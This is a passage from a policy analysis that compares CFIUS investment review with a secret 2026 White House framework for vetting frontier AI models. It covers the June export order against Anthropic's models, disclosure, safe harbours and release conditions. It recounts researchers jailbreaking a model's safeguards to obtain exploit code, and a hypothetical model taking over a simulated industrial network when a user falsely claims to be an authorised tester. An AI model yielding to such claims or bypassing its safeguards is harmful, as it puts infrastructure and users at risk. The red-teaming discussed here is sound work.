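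OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and sent joint comments, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They reportedly asked to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies joined a meeting about the framework on 4 August, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and a start-up that hasn't read the rules can't plan a release around them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, saw the exclusion of open-source developers as a benefit to large companies.

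Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* gives the most detail on what the framework contains. Companies can submit closed models, whose weights they keep private, and the government reviews them under agreed security terms. The framework expressly does not restrict open models after their release, so the releases that nobody can reverse get the least oversight.

The public also hasn't learned which developers take part. The NSA's deputy director would not name them in August (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

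Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Democrats in Congress were still pressing for answers in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

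On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The government provided an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. The records include the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government identified as its record on legal authority.

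The other 28 records are mostly emails in which officials told AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a covered model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 for partners on 26 June.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November, and the framework was still unpublished.

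The table compares what outsiders can learn about each process.

| | CFIUS | The AI framework |
|---|---|---|
| **What is covered** | Public statute and regulations | Classified threshold |
| **Time allowed** | Public, including when each stage starts | Up to 30 days under the order, with no public rule on when they start |
| **Evidence** | Filings confidential, threat analysis classified | Tests classified |
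| **Explanation to the company** | Unclassified evidence before the President takes its property, under *Ralls* | No public requirement |
| **Results** | Annual figures for notices, investigations and outcomes | No published figures |

### Criticism and the government's reasons

Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to publish "baffling". Forlini quotes him objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy is hard to reconcile with voluntary participation, because a company can't give informed consent to rules it hasn't seen. Companies that take part have presumably read the rules, but their competitors, customers and investors haven't.

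De Mooy thinks classification should protect specific technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. She wants annual figures, unclassified reports to Congress and prompt public notice when officials restrict a model. She is also concerned about the list of approved partners. About 100 organisations had early access by August, with no published criteria, so a hospital or small security company that was left out could not tell whether it had failed a test or just lacked contacts in Washington.

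Adam Conner made the broadest criticism, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner, who leads technology policy at that left-leaning think tank, accepts that a President may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the government's restrictions on Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. He objects that outsiders can't tell whether they were. Under secret rules, he writes, officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. He raises this as a possibility and has no evidence that it happened. He wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any restriction, and perhaps to give itself the power to override one.

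By October, few of the unknowns had been resolved. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still asked which models the framework covers, who can read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests frontier models itself.

The White House at first gave no real reason for the secrecy. An official told Axios that unclassified information is not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast". The White House later argued that parts of the evaluation had to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. That is a good reason to withhold the tests, but Protect Democracy was asking for the unclassified parts.

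Bot Mutiny reports that the government, in the October letter, withheld the framework under legal exemptions for national security, cybersecurity information protected by a 2015 law, and privileged communications within the executive branch. It withheld the partner lists partly on the grounds that developers' customer lists are confidential.

The case for keeping the partner lists secret is fairly strong, because a foreign intelligence service that wanted to steal an unreleased model could use them to find the partner with the weakest security. The criteria for choosing partners could be published without naming anyone, so that argument doesn't apply to them.

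The case for withholding the entire framework is harder to accept. The August remark seemed to imply the document was unclassified, while the October letter claimed its release could cause grave damage to national security. Both could be true if the official was speaking generally, or if someone classified the document later. But a framework that mainly sets out deadlines, confidentiality terms and the handling of a developer's property resembles the CFIUS regulations, which are public. If a few sentences reveal how the NSA tests models, officials could black them out and release the rest. The government maintains that no part can be separated.

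Defenders of the framework can reply that a voluntary process doesn't need the safeguards of a compulsory one, because a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse them and nobody has taken its property. But the voluntary arrangement is also hard to challenge in court. If officials ask a developer to wait and it agrees, there may be no order to contest, and the *Ralls* protections may never apply. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request two weeks after officials had restricted Anthropic's models by order. A developer in that position has to weigh the request against what might follow a refusal, without a right to see the evidence in either case.

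### Public thresholds and a summary for the developer

A compromise would combine De Mooy's public threshold and secret tests with an unclassified summary for the developer if officials decide to hold its model. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria for sorting systems by risk. But a developer can learn from a public threshold only when officials will review its model, so officials would need to use the summary to explain why they are holding it.

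The value of a summary depends on how specific it is. Suppose officials hold an invented model because it attacked a simulated water plant. They could tell its developer any of the following:

| What officials disclose | What the developer can do | What a leak would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The model has dangerous cyber capabilities | Very little | Almost nothing |
| In 14 of 40 runs, the model took control of a simulated industrial network, usually after the user claimed to be an authorised tester | Repeat the experiment, teach the model to distrust that claim and test it again | The general kind of test and one weakness in the safeguards |
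| Full transcripts, with the equipment and the software flaw | Repair the problem faster | A working attack on real water plants |

A law should require the second version. It gives the developer a result to dispute and a problem to fix, and officials can keep the flaw secret until the manufacturer repairs it. The first version would satisfy a rule that only demanded "reasons", so the law would have to require officials to state the type of danger, how often and under what conditions it appeared, and which safeguards failed.

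De Mooy would go further and require written reasons tied to published standards, only narrow redactions, a statement of how the restriction could be lifted, and an appeal to another government authority. She would also limit officials to a fixed set of outcomes, from full release to restriction under a named legal power. That would make it harder to leave a model without a decision, as CFIUS leaves a company when it reaches no conclusion on the company's declaration.

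Each bill would give a developer part of this. The 2024 Senate bill would require officials to explain a prohibition. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have to tell a developer what to change before it could expect the change. But an instruction without a reason can be burdensome to follow. If the NSA recommended that the model refuse all questions about industrial equipment, a developer that knew about the false "authorised tester" claim could propose a much narrower fix.

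A summary fails when the decisive fact comes from intelligence rather than a test. Officials might hold a model because an informant reports that a foreign service has recruited one of the developer's engineers. Any useful summary could alert the engineer. Officials could instead brief one or two senior employees who hold security clearances and are not under suspicion themselves. Some developers already do classified work for the government. A foreign buyer would rarely have this option, because the United States doesn't normally clear foreign citizens.

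Some of the government's evidence will still be secret. The CFIUS statute lets judges read such evidence privately, and an AI law could copy the procedure. Judges are not experts in testing models, so the law could also let the court appoint a specialist with a security clearance to question the evidence on the developer's behalf. Without that specialist, an error in a classified report could go uncorrected through both the review and the appeal.

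Timing matters as much as access. Ralls won the right to see the evidence 21 months after the president's order, long after it needed it, and a frontier model could be obsolete by then. In a 30-day review, officials might have to deliver the summary by day 20 and give the developer five days to reply, which would leave five days to consider the reply. That schedule would force officials to finish most of their testing in under three weeks. If they found something serious on day 27, they would need a short extension to give the developer a few days to answer.

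### How much a developer needs to know

American courts usually weigh how much a person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far extra procedure would reduce that risk, and how much the procedure would burden the government. A developer has a good argument on the second factor because it knows the model better than the reviewer does. Officials might report that a model had invented a new attack that the developer could trace to a public website in the model's training data. Or the testers might have used a version without the filters that customers would get. The developer can correct these mistakes only if it learns what the testers found.

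A foreign buyer can correct factual errors about itself, but it often can't remove the security risk. It can sell a subsidiary or give up a board seat, but it can't change its nationality or its past dealings with a military. A developer, by contrast, can retrain a model, add safeguards or limit who uses it. Most holds would be meant to get such fixes made, so withholding the findings from the developer would defeat much of the purpose.

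Because a developer knows its own model better than the government does, it can also sometimes manage with less disclosure. Once it knows that the model attacks industrial networks, it can run its own experiments and may find the cause without seeing the government's experiments. A buyer who learns only that CFIUS is worried about "military ties" can't run an experiment to find out what is in the intelligence file.

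The developer also has a strong interest in explaining away a bad result, so officials should repeat a disputed test before they accept its account. A developer that sees the test questions can train its model to pass them. CFIUS doesn't face this danger, because a buyer can't change its history after it learns what investigators asked. A developer should therefore see more of the findings than a foreign buyer does, but not the complete test. Officials could give it 20 of the 200 questions as examples and use the other 180 to check the repair. If the new version passed the 20 but failed many of the others, they would know that the developer had taught it the examples without removing the danger.

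## Whether review after the fact can make up for a missed filing

CFIUS can review a deal that nobody filed, even years after the buyer took over, and the President can make the buyer sell. If officials could act as effectively against an AI model after its release, Congress could let developers decide whether to submit models beforehand. But late CFIUS orders have changed who owns a company without recovering what the buyer had already copied. Withdrawing a model is easier than undoing a takeover if the model runs only on its developer's computers, but much harder if its weights have been published.

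### How CFIUS finds unfiled deals

The Treasury employs staff to look for deals that companies didn't file, which CFIUS calls non-notified transactions. According to CFIUS, in 2025 they used commercial databases, news and classified reports, referrals from other agencies, notices from Congress, tips from the public and companies' own admissions. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2024 mentions a case that began with a public tip and ended in a presidential prohibition. The case evidently involved MineOne, a company with Chinese owners that had bought land near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and used it for cryptocurrency mining.

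According to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2023, if an unfiled deal may fall within CFIUS's authority and raise a security concern, CFIUS contacts the companies and asks for information. If the concern remains, it asks them to file a notice. If the companies refuse, any member agency can start a review. The 2024 rule that raised the penalties for not filing also expanded the information CFIUS can demand in these inquiries and made it easier for CFIUS to issue subpoenas.

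CFIUS's power to call in a deal never expires, as HSF Kramer points out. But under the regulations, more than three years after a deal closes, only the Treasury Secretary can start the review for the government, after consulting the committee's other members.

CFIUS says it identifies thousands of possible cases a year. It looked more closely at 98 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 before deciding which justified an official inquiry. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Releases 2023 Annual Report* (2024), which gives filing requests as percentages.

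| Year | Official inquiries | Filings requested | Share of inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 135 | about 8 | 6% |
| 2022 | 84 | about 11 | 13% |
| 2023 | 60 | 13 | 22% |
| 2024 | 76 | 12 | 16% |
| 2025 | 62 | 9 | 15% |

Another three companies in 2023, five in 2024 and two in 2025 filed after CFIUS contacted them but before it formally asked them to. Clifford Chance thinks the government shutdown probably explains the fall in inquiries in 2025.

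Most unfiled deals therefore never lead to a request, probably because most are harmless. The figures don't measure how many dangerous deals CFIUS missed. CFIUS describes the cases it does pursue as among the most complex it considers, and says in its 2023 report that they often need conditions.

Companies that fail to make a required filing have so far faced few consequences. CFIUS formally found one such violation in 2024 and two in 2025, and it disclosed no fine for a missed filing in its reports for 2023 to 2025.

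### Grindr, TikTok and Jupiter Systems

Kunlun, a Chinese games company, bought about 60 percent of the American dating app Grindr in January 2016 and the rest two years later. It didn't ask CFIUS to clear the purchase. Grindr held its users' locations, private messages and, in many cases, HIV status, which a foreign intelligence service could use for blackmail. In May 2019 Kunlun agreed with CFIUS to sell the app by June 2020, so the President didn't have to order the sale.

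Former employees told Reuters that Kunlun had given engineers in Beijing access to the personal data of millions of Americans. Selling Grindr could end that access but couldn't prove that nobody had kept a copy. Kunlun also profited from the forced sale, since it had bought Grindr for about $245 million and sold it for about $608 million.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, bought Musical.ly in November 2017 without filing. Musical.ly was a video app with a large American audience, and ByteDance moved its users to TikTok the following August. On 14 August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up, within 90 days, the assets that supported TikTok in the United States and the data of its American users. ByteDance also had to destroy every copy of the data and certify that it had done so.

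ByteDance challenged the order in court, and CFIUS extended the deadline twice. The last extension ran out in December 2020, and nobody enforced the order. The Biden administration paused the lawsuit and negotiated with the company over safeguards, without success. Congress then passed the 2024 TikTok statute. In January 2026, more than eight years after it bought Musical.ly, ByteDance moved the American business into a joint venture in which it kept just under 20 percent.

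The longest gap between a purchase and an order to sell was more than five years. Suirui, a Chinese videoconferencing company, bought Jupiter Systems in February 2020. Jupiter is a California company whose equipment runs the large video walls in control rooms, including military ones. On 8 July 2025, Trump gave Suirui 120 days to sell Jupiter because of the risk that someone could tamper with its products.

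| Buyer and purchase | Closed | Order, or agreement to sell | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunlun, Grindr (first stake) | January 2016 | May 2019 | 40 months |
| ByteDance, Musical.ly | November 2017 | August 2020 | 33 months |
| Suirui, Jupiter Systems | February 2020 | July 2025 | 65 months |
| MineOne, land in Wyoming | June 2022 | May 2024 | 23 months |
| HieFo, a chip business of EMCORE | April 2024 | January 2026 | 20 months |

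CFIUS can move faster. Ralls received its order about six months after it bought the Oregon wind farms without filing first. But even six months is a long time if the danger is that a buyer will copy something.

A forced sale removes the buyer's votes and board seats, and stops it from directing the staff or collecting more data. But engineers keep what they have learned, and customers would still have to inspect or replace the products that Jupiter sold during its five years under Suirui. Similarly, ByteDance was required to certify that it had destroyed its data, but an auditor can confirm only that a known server is empty, not that no other copy exists.

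### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government had already seen a preview, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Bessent about the findings.

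On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The company now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly Shaky* reports that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, and that the letter didn't mention cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

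Anthropic spent the next two weeks examining the report with the government and Amazon. It says that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also says that government testers at CAISI found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

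All of this comes from the company that received the order. Rasser wrote in late July that it was still unclear whether anyone independent had confirmed Amazon's claims.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

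### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

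Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It cited an export regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the regulation an odd choice. The order applied to Canadians and Danes as well as Russians, and the letter didn't identify the military intelligence uses the models enabled.

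A more basic doubt is whether using a hosted model counts as an export at all. The export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as sending it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

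The Department could reply that a model's answers can also reveal the technology. A rival can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay cites the deemed-export rule as a precedent against this argument, because the rule doesn't cover a program's compiled form, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

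The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, under which particular answers would count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. However, the order restricted the models themselves and didn't identify any such answers.

Anthropic chose to cooperate instead of suing, but its customer Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government in Washington, DC, on 23 June. Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion also relied on its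 contractual right to use Fable 5, which it had built its platform around.

Legion argued that no statute authorised the order. The emergency economic powers act, for example, excludes "informational materials". Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make a decision of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had struck down the President's emergency tariffs in February, and Legion hoped for a similar result.

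The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. There is no publicly known ruling in the case, and it is unclear whether Legion is still pursuing it. A judge could dismiss the suit because there is no longer an order to cancel, unless Legion showed that the government was likely to issue another. The Commerce Department may therefore be able to use the same legal theory again before any court has ruled on it.

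A buyer that receives a CFIUS order would find this kind of argument harder to make, because Congress expressly gave the President power over completed deals. CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's record on AI showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

### What a developer can take back

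The June order was legally doubtful, but it took effect within hours. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the same letter could have stopped the company from offering the model, but not anyone else from running it.

| After release, can the developer… | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| stop people using it? | Yes, by switching off access | No, because existing copies keep working |
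| repair a safeguard? | Yes, for every user at once | Only for people who choose the new version, and they can remove the safeguard |
| limit it to some users? | Yes, as with Mythos 5 on 26 June | No |
| take back what users have already obtained? | No | No |

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on a Friday, and researchers discover over the weekend that the model can plan an attack on a water system. By Monday, the website hosting the weights can remove them, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model. This would inconvenience casual users. But if 10,000 people had already downloaded the weights, any of them could post the file elsewhere, and a serious attacker would keep their copy.

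The government's legal position may also weaken once the weights are public. The export rules exempt widely available software, but giving unpublished weights to a foreigner is probably a release of technology. Officials who rely on export controls therefore have their best legal argument before publication, which is also the only time a restriction can work.

Switching off a hosted model stops further misuse, but by then a user may have saved working attack code or used the model's answers to train another model. In June, three days passed between the release and the order, which is very fast by CFIUS standards but long enough for a capable hacker. The speed was also partly luck, because the government acted on a warning from another company.

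An AI release is easy to notice, unlike an unfiled takeover. Officials don't need commercial databases to find out that a well-known company has launched a chatbot. But they would struggle to learn what an unreviewed model can do, and whether its developer is using a more powerful one internally.

Withdrawing a model can also be more disruptive than holding it back, because customers come to depend on it. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks now build on models that the government could switch off without warning. Before release, nobody outside the developer and its testers relies on the model, so holding it back disappoints customers without interrupting their work.

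Supporters of voluntary filing therefore have a reasonable case for relying on later action against hosted models whose misuse would be gradual and visible. The case is weaker when a single use could cause a catastrophe, and it fails for open-weight models.

### Whether developers would file out of fear

The threat of CFIUS acting after a deal closes encourages companies to file because filing removes most of that threat. Squire Patton Boggs' *CFIUS Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2024 Released* (2025) advises that many deals probably don't need a filing, but warns that after closing, the risk of an inquiry often falls entirely on the investor, since the seller has been paid and may not care.

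A buyer's choice comes down to a simple calculation:

Value of filing = (*p* − *q*) × *L* − *C*

Here *p* is the chance of a later order if the buyer doesn't file, *q* is the chance if it files and gets clearance, *L* is the loss from such an order, and *C* is the cost of filing. Suppose a forced sale would cost a buyer $20 million, filing would cost $1 million and the chance of an order without filing is 10 percent. Safe harbour reduces *q* almost to zero, so filing is worth about $1 million:

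(0.10 − 0) × $20 million − $1 million = $1 million

If CFIUS could still order the sale after clearing the deal, and the chance of that order remained 10 percent, the buyer would lose $1 million by filing. A higher threat alone wouldn't change that, because it would increase *p* and *q* together.

The June episode looks more like the second calculation. Anthropic had shown the government its model before release, and the order came anyway. A developer that watched this could conclude that early access informs officials without protecting the company.

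Developers still cooperated. After the episode, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, computing power, staff to help with testing, and prompt warnings of serious jailbreaks. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release when officials asked. De Mooy thinks developers probably expect resisting to hurt them more than complying, so fear may be enough to get large companies to file if they expect to deal with the same officials for years. Fear is a weaker reason to file for a small developer that officials may never notice, or for one that publishes its weights and knows nobody can recall them.

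If a report of one jailbreak can lead to a model's worldwide shutdown, a developer also has a reason to fix the next one without telling anyone. De Mooy suggests a milder incentive, letting companies advertise that a model completed the government's 30-day review. That might help sell a model to a bank, but it wouldn't protect the developer from a later order.

### What an AI safe harbour could promise

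CFIUS clearance gives strong protection because CFIUS can't reopen a deal over a danger that nobody knew about. If a cleared buyer becomes friendly with a hostile government five years later, CFIUS generally can't revisit the purchase.

An AI law could not safely promise as much, because people often discover what a model can do only after millions of them have tried it. Anthropic says that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks. If clearance held regardless of later discoveries, officials could be forced to leave a dangerous model online, but a clearance that lapsed with every new jailbreak would be worthless to the developer.

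Congress could set separate rules for penalizing a developer and for restricting its model. A developer that had filed honestly would face no penalty for releasing the model, whatever anyone found later. Officials could still restrict the model, but only if they had new evidence of a serious danger. Weaknesses that the reviewers had already known about and accepted would not count.

The law would also need a way to decide which discoveries are serious. Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would consider how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's account of June is right, the Amazon method would score very low on the first measure, because small models could do the same thing. Also on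 that account, a safe harbour based on this scale would have prevented the shutdown. But developers have an interest in giving their own jailbreaks low scores, so someone independent would have to do the scoring.

The safe harbour could depend on developers reporting problems, so that they have less reason to hide them. A developer might have to tell officials within three days of confirming a serious new capability, and would lose the safe harbour if it concealed one. This duty would last as long as the model was in use, unlike a buyer's duty to CFIUS, which mostly concerns what the buyer discloses before clearance.

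For published weights, the government would give up little by promising not to order a recall, since a recall wouldn't work. The developer could still benefit from protection against penalties if someone later misused the model. But reviewers would be granting that protection during their only chance to stop the release, so they would have good reason to demand more evidence than for a hosted model. They would also have to test the model without its safeguards, because anyone who downloads it can remove them.

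## Whether conditions can replace prohibition

Officials who find a danger in a new model could allow its release on conditions, as CFIUS does with takeovers, instead of blocking it or letting it out unchanged. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and sets of conditions, whereas Presidents have prohibited only 11 deals since 1990.

In 2025, CFIUS cleared 15 notices under mitigation agreements, and presidential orders stopped two deals. Counting only the orders understates how often CFIUS stops a deal, because companies usually give up before the President has to act. CFIUS reports that companies abandoned another seven deals because CFIUS could find no conditions that would remove the risk or because they rejected its terms, which brings the number ended by security concerns to nine.

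Conditions can also help officials carry out a refusal. In seven of the cases that companies abandoned in 2025, CFIUS used an agreement or conditions to limit the remaining risk. Conditions can even follow a prohibition, as when U.S. Steel's buyer accepted an agreement after one President had prohibited the purchase.

### How CFIUS makes an agreement

By law, CFIUS must consider whether an agreement is likely to work and whether officials can verify the companies' compliance and monitor it over the long term. The lead agency negotiates the terms with the companies, and these talks are a common reason companies refile a notice. After the companies sign, CFIUS clears the deal and the Treasury chooses one or more agencies to enforce the terms.

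CFIUS used agreements before Congress gave it express power to make them in 2007. Treasury officials quoted in GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) said that it originally relied on the government's general authority to sign contracts. Federal officials could probably sign a similar contract with a willing AI developer without waiting for a review law.

Suppose CFIUS had found a risk in the investment in Larkfield, the fictional satellite sensor start-up, because the investor wanted a board seat and its director might pass on the sensor design. An agreement might keep the design on a separate computer network, let only approved employees open the files and bar the director from meetings about the design. Larkfield would appoint a government-approved security officer and report any suspected breach, and an outside auditor would check the network every year. The investor would keep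 its 10 percent stake and its say in ordinary business.

GAO examined 19 real agreements:

- 17 required the company to hire people who met specific criteria.
- 16 gave officials the right to enter and inspect.
- 11 required the company to adopt particular policies or procedures.
- Eight required an outside auditor or monitor.

One agreement gave the company 14 days to nominate a security officer, who had to be eligible for a Secret clearance and hold no nationality other than American. The sample was too small to represent all agreements. Other measures CFIUS used in 2025 included requiring companies to guarantee supplies to the government and to ask officials before moving stored data.

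The company chooses and pays for the auditor, although officials can reject its choice. Heifetz and Grotto want CFIUS to set standards for auditors and monitors. An AI law would need such standards even more, because few organisations can test a frontier model, and those that can may depend on the same few developers for work.

### Monitoring, breaches and the T-Mobile penalty

CFIUS had about five active agreements in 2000 and almost 230 in 2022. Agencies have hired more staff to monitor them, and the Defense Department aims to give each case officer about 15. Officials may bring Navy engineers or Energy Department physicists on site visits to check technical details.

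They made 40 such visits in 2025, about half as many as in 2024. At that rate, the average agreement would get a visit about once every six years:

234 agreements ÷ 40 visits a year = 5.85 years

The average overstates how little oversight companies get, because officials visit the riskier companies first and also rely on reports and auditors. The long funding lapse probably also reduced the number of visits. But an AI model could be released and retired between two visits.

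Most breaches are minor, such as a missed reporting deadline, and officials usually respond with a plan to prevent another one. Every CFIUS member must agree to a fine, and officials told GAO that the lack of a written process for making this decision delayed enforcement. They had similar trouble ending agreements that had outlived their purpose, which typically took many months. Treasury told GAO in February 2025 that the members had agreed on a procedure for ending agreements and would consider every two years whether to end each one.

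By October 2023, CFIUS had publicly reported only two fines for breaking conditions, of $1 million and $750,000. In August 2024 it announced a $60 million fine, the largest in its history, against T-Mobile, which is majority-owned by the German company Deutsche Telekom. T-Mobile had signed an agreement to get clearance for its $23 billion purchase of Sprint. CFIUS found that T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021 and to report some incidents promptly. The late reports delayed the government's response, and CFIUS concluded that the breaches had harmed national security, according to the law firm Hunton.

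T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's. According to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024), the company said the problems affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, that the data never left the law enforcement community, and that it had reported the matter in time.

T-Mobile was the first company CFIUS named in a penalty case. White & Case's *CFIUS Announces Enforcement Updates, Including Details on Large Penalty Assessments* explains that CFIUS may disclose more when a company has already made its review or its obligations public. The Treasury also published a list of eight enforcement actions. *CFIUS Shows Enforcement Teeth in Record T-Mobile Penalty* (Wholey, 2024) reports that seven were for breaking mitigation agreements and one was for false statements.

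The fine was about 0.26 percent of Sprint's purchase price, and it came about three years after the last incident. A late fine can still deter other companies that have signed agreements. It would do less to enforce a condition on an AI model, since a developer could break the condition, sell the model for its entire commercial life and pay the fine afterwards. The power to quickly suspend access to a hosted model would matter more than a large fine.

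### The seller who keeps the money

CFIUS can fine a company for giving it false information, missing a mandatory filing or breaking a mitigation agreement. Floyd points out that none of these penalties applies to an American owner who sells an entire business to a foreign buyer in a deal that didn't require a filing. If CFIUS later finds a threat, the buyer may have to sell while the former owner keeps the money. This happened in the Ralls case, where the government took no action against the sellers of the wind farm companies.

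Floyd argues that such owners have good reason not to file. Filing costs money, and CFIUS might impose conditions that make the sale less profitable. He wants the Treasury to be able to take back a seller's earnings if a deal turns out to threaten national security.

This would be hard on a seller who honestly thought the deal was harmless. The law let that seller choose whether to file, and the threat may come from something only the buyer or the intelligence agencies knew. A fairer rule might apply only to sellers who knew of the danger and didn't disclose it.

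Conditions on AI releases could have a similar gap, because they bind only the companies that accept them. Suppose a start-up promises to sell its model only to vetted hospitals, then sells the weights to another company and closes. The new owner never made the promise, and the start-up no longer exists to pay a fine. A condition on a model should therefore require any buyer of the weights to accept the same terms before the sale.

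### The 2025 turn against open-ended agreements

The White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025), a memorandum to the Treasury Secretary and other officials, challenged the way CFIUS uses conditions. It criticised "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" agreements, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Announces America First Investment Policy*. According to LexBlog, the policy would end agreements of this kind for investors from foreign adversaries such as China. Crowell & Moring expects agreements with allied investors to include target dates.

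A target date works well when the company can complete the fix, such as replacing a risky piece of software, but less well when a foreign owner could misuse access it keeps for years. If CFIUS can't sign a long-term agreement with that owner, it may have to either clear the deal without enough protection or refuse it.

The policy has not yet clearly changed the mitigation figures. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) calculates that CFIUS cleared about 14 percent of notices with mitigation in 2022, 15 percent in 2023 and 8 percent in 2024. The share was about 7 percent in 2025. Most of the fall came before the policy. The wider count, which includes temporary measures and abandoned deals, was 25 notices in both 2024 and 2025.

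### Conditions that suit a model

The legal test for CFIUS conditions is that they should work and that officials should be able to check them, and it applies equally well to AI. The table describes four conditions that officials might set for a model that runs on its developer's computers.

| Condition | What it could achieve | How officials could check it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
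| **Staged access:** a small group gets the model first | Limits early harm and gives defenders time to repair software | Inspect customer records | Some dangers appear only when millions of people use the model |
| **Vetted users:** only approved organisations get the most dangerous abilities | Keeps those abilities from most criminals | Audit identity checks and the list of users | Someone steals an account or passes on the model's answers |
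| **A patch before wider release:** the developer repairs a named weakness | Removes a danger that officials already know about | Repeat the test with new questions | Attackers find another way around the safeguards |
| **Monitoring of misuse:** the developer detects and stops abusive users | Catches attacks that nobody predicted | Send harmless imitation attacks and see whether the developer notices | An attacker splits the work among many accounts |

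Patching can end once the fix passes a test, so it fits the administration's preference for target dates. Monitoring has to continue for as long as people use the model. It also intrudes on customers, since the developer may have to read conversations that software has flagged. Vetting can be unfair to small organisations unless officials publish the criteria.

The conditions work best together. Officials could give vetted security companies a model with few safeguards, use their reports to fix the public version, and then monitor it for misuse. They would need to decide in advance what result would end each stage, or a temporary restriction could continue indefinitely.

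### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

The closest American example so far is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. The company announced three models on 26 June 2026 and gave them to a small group of partners. The public got access 13 days later, on 9 July.

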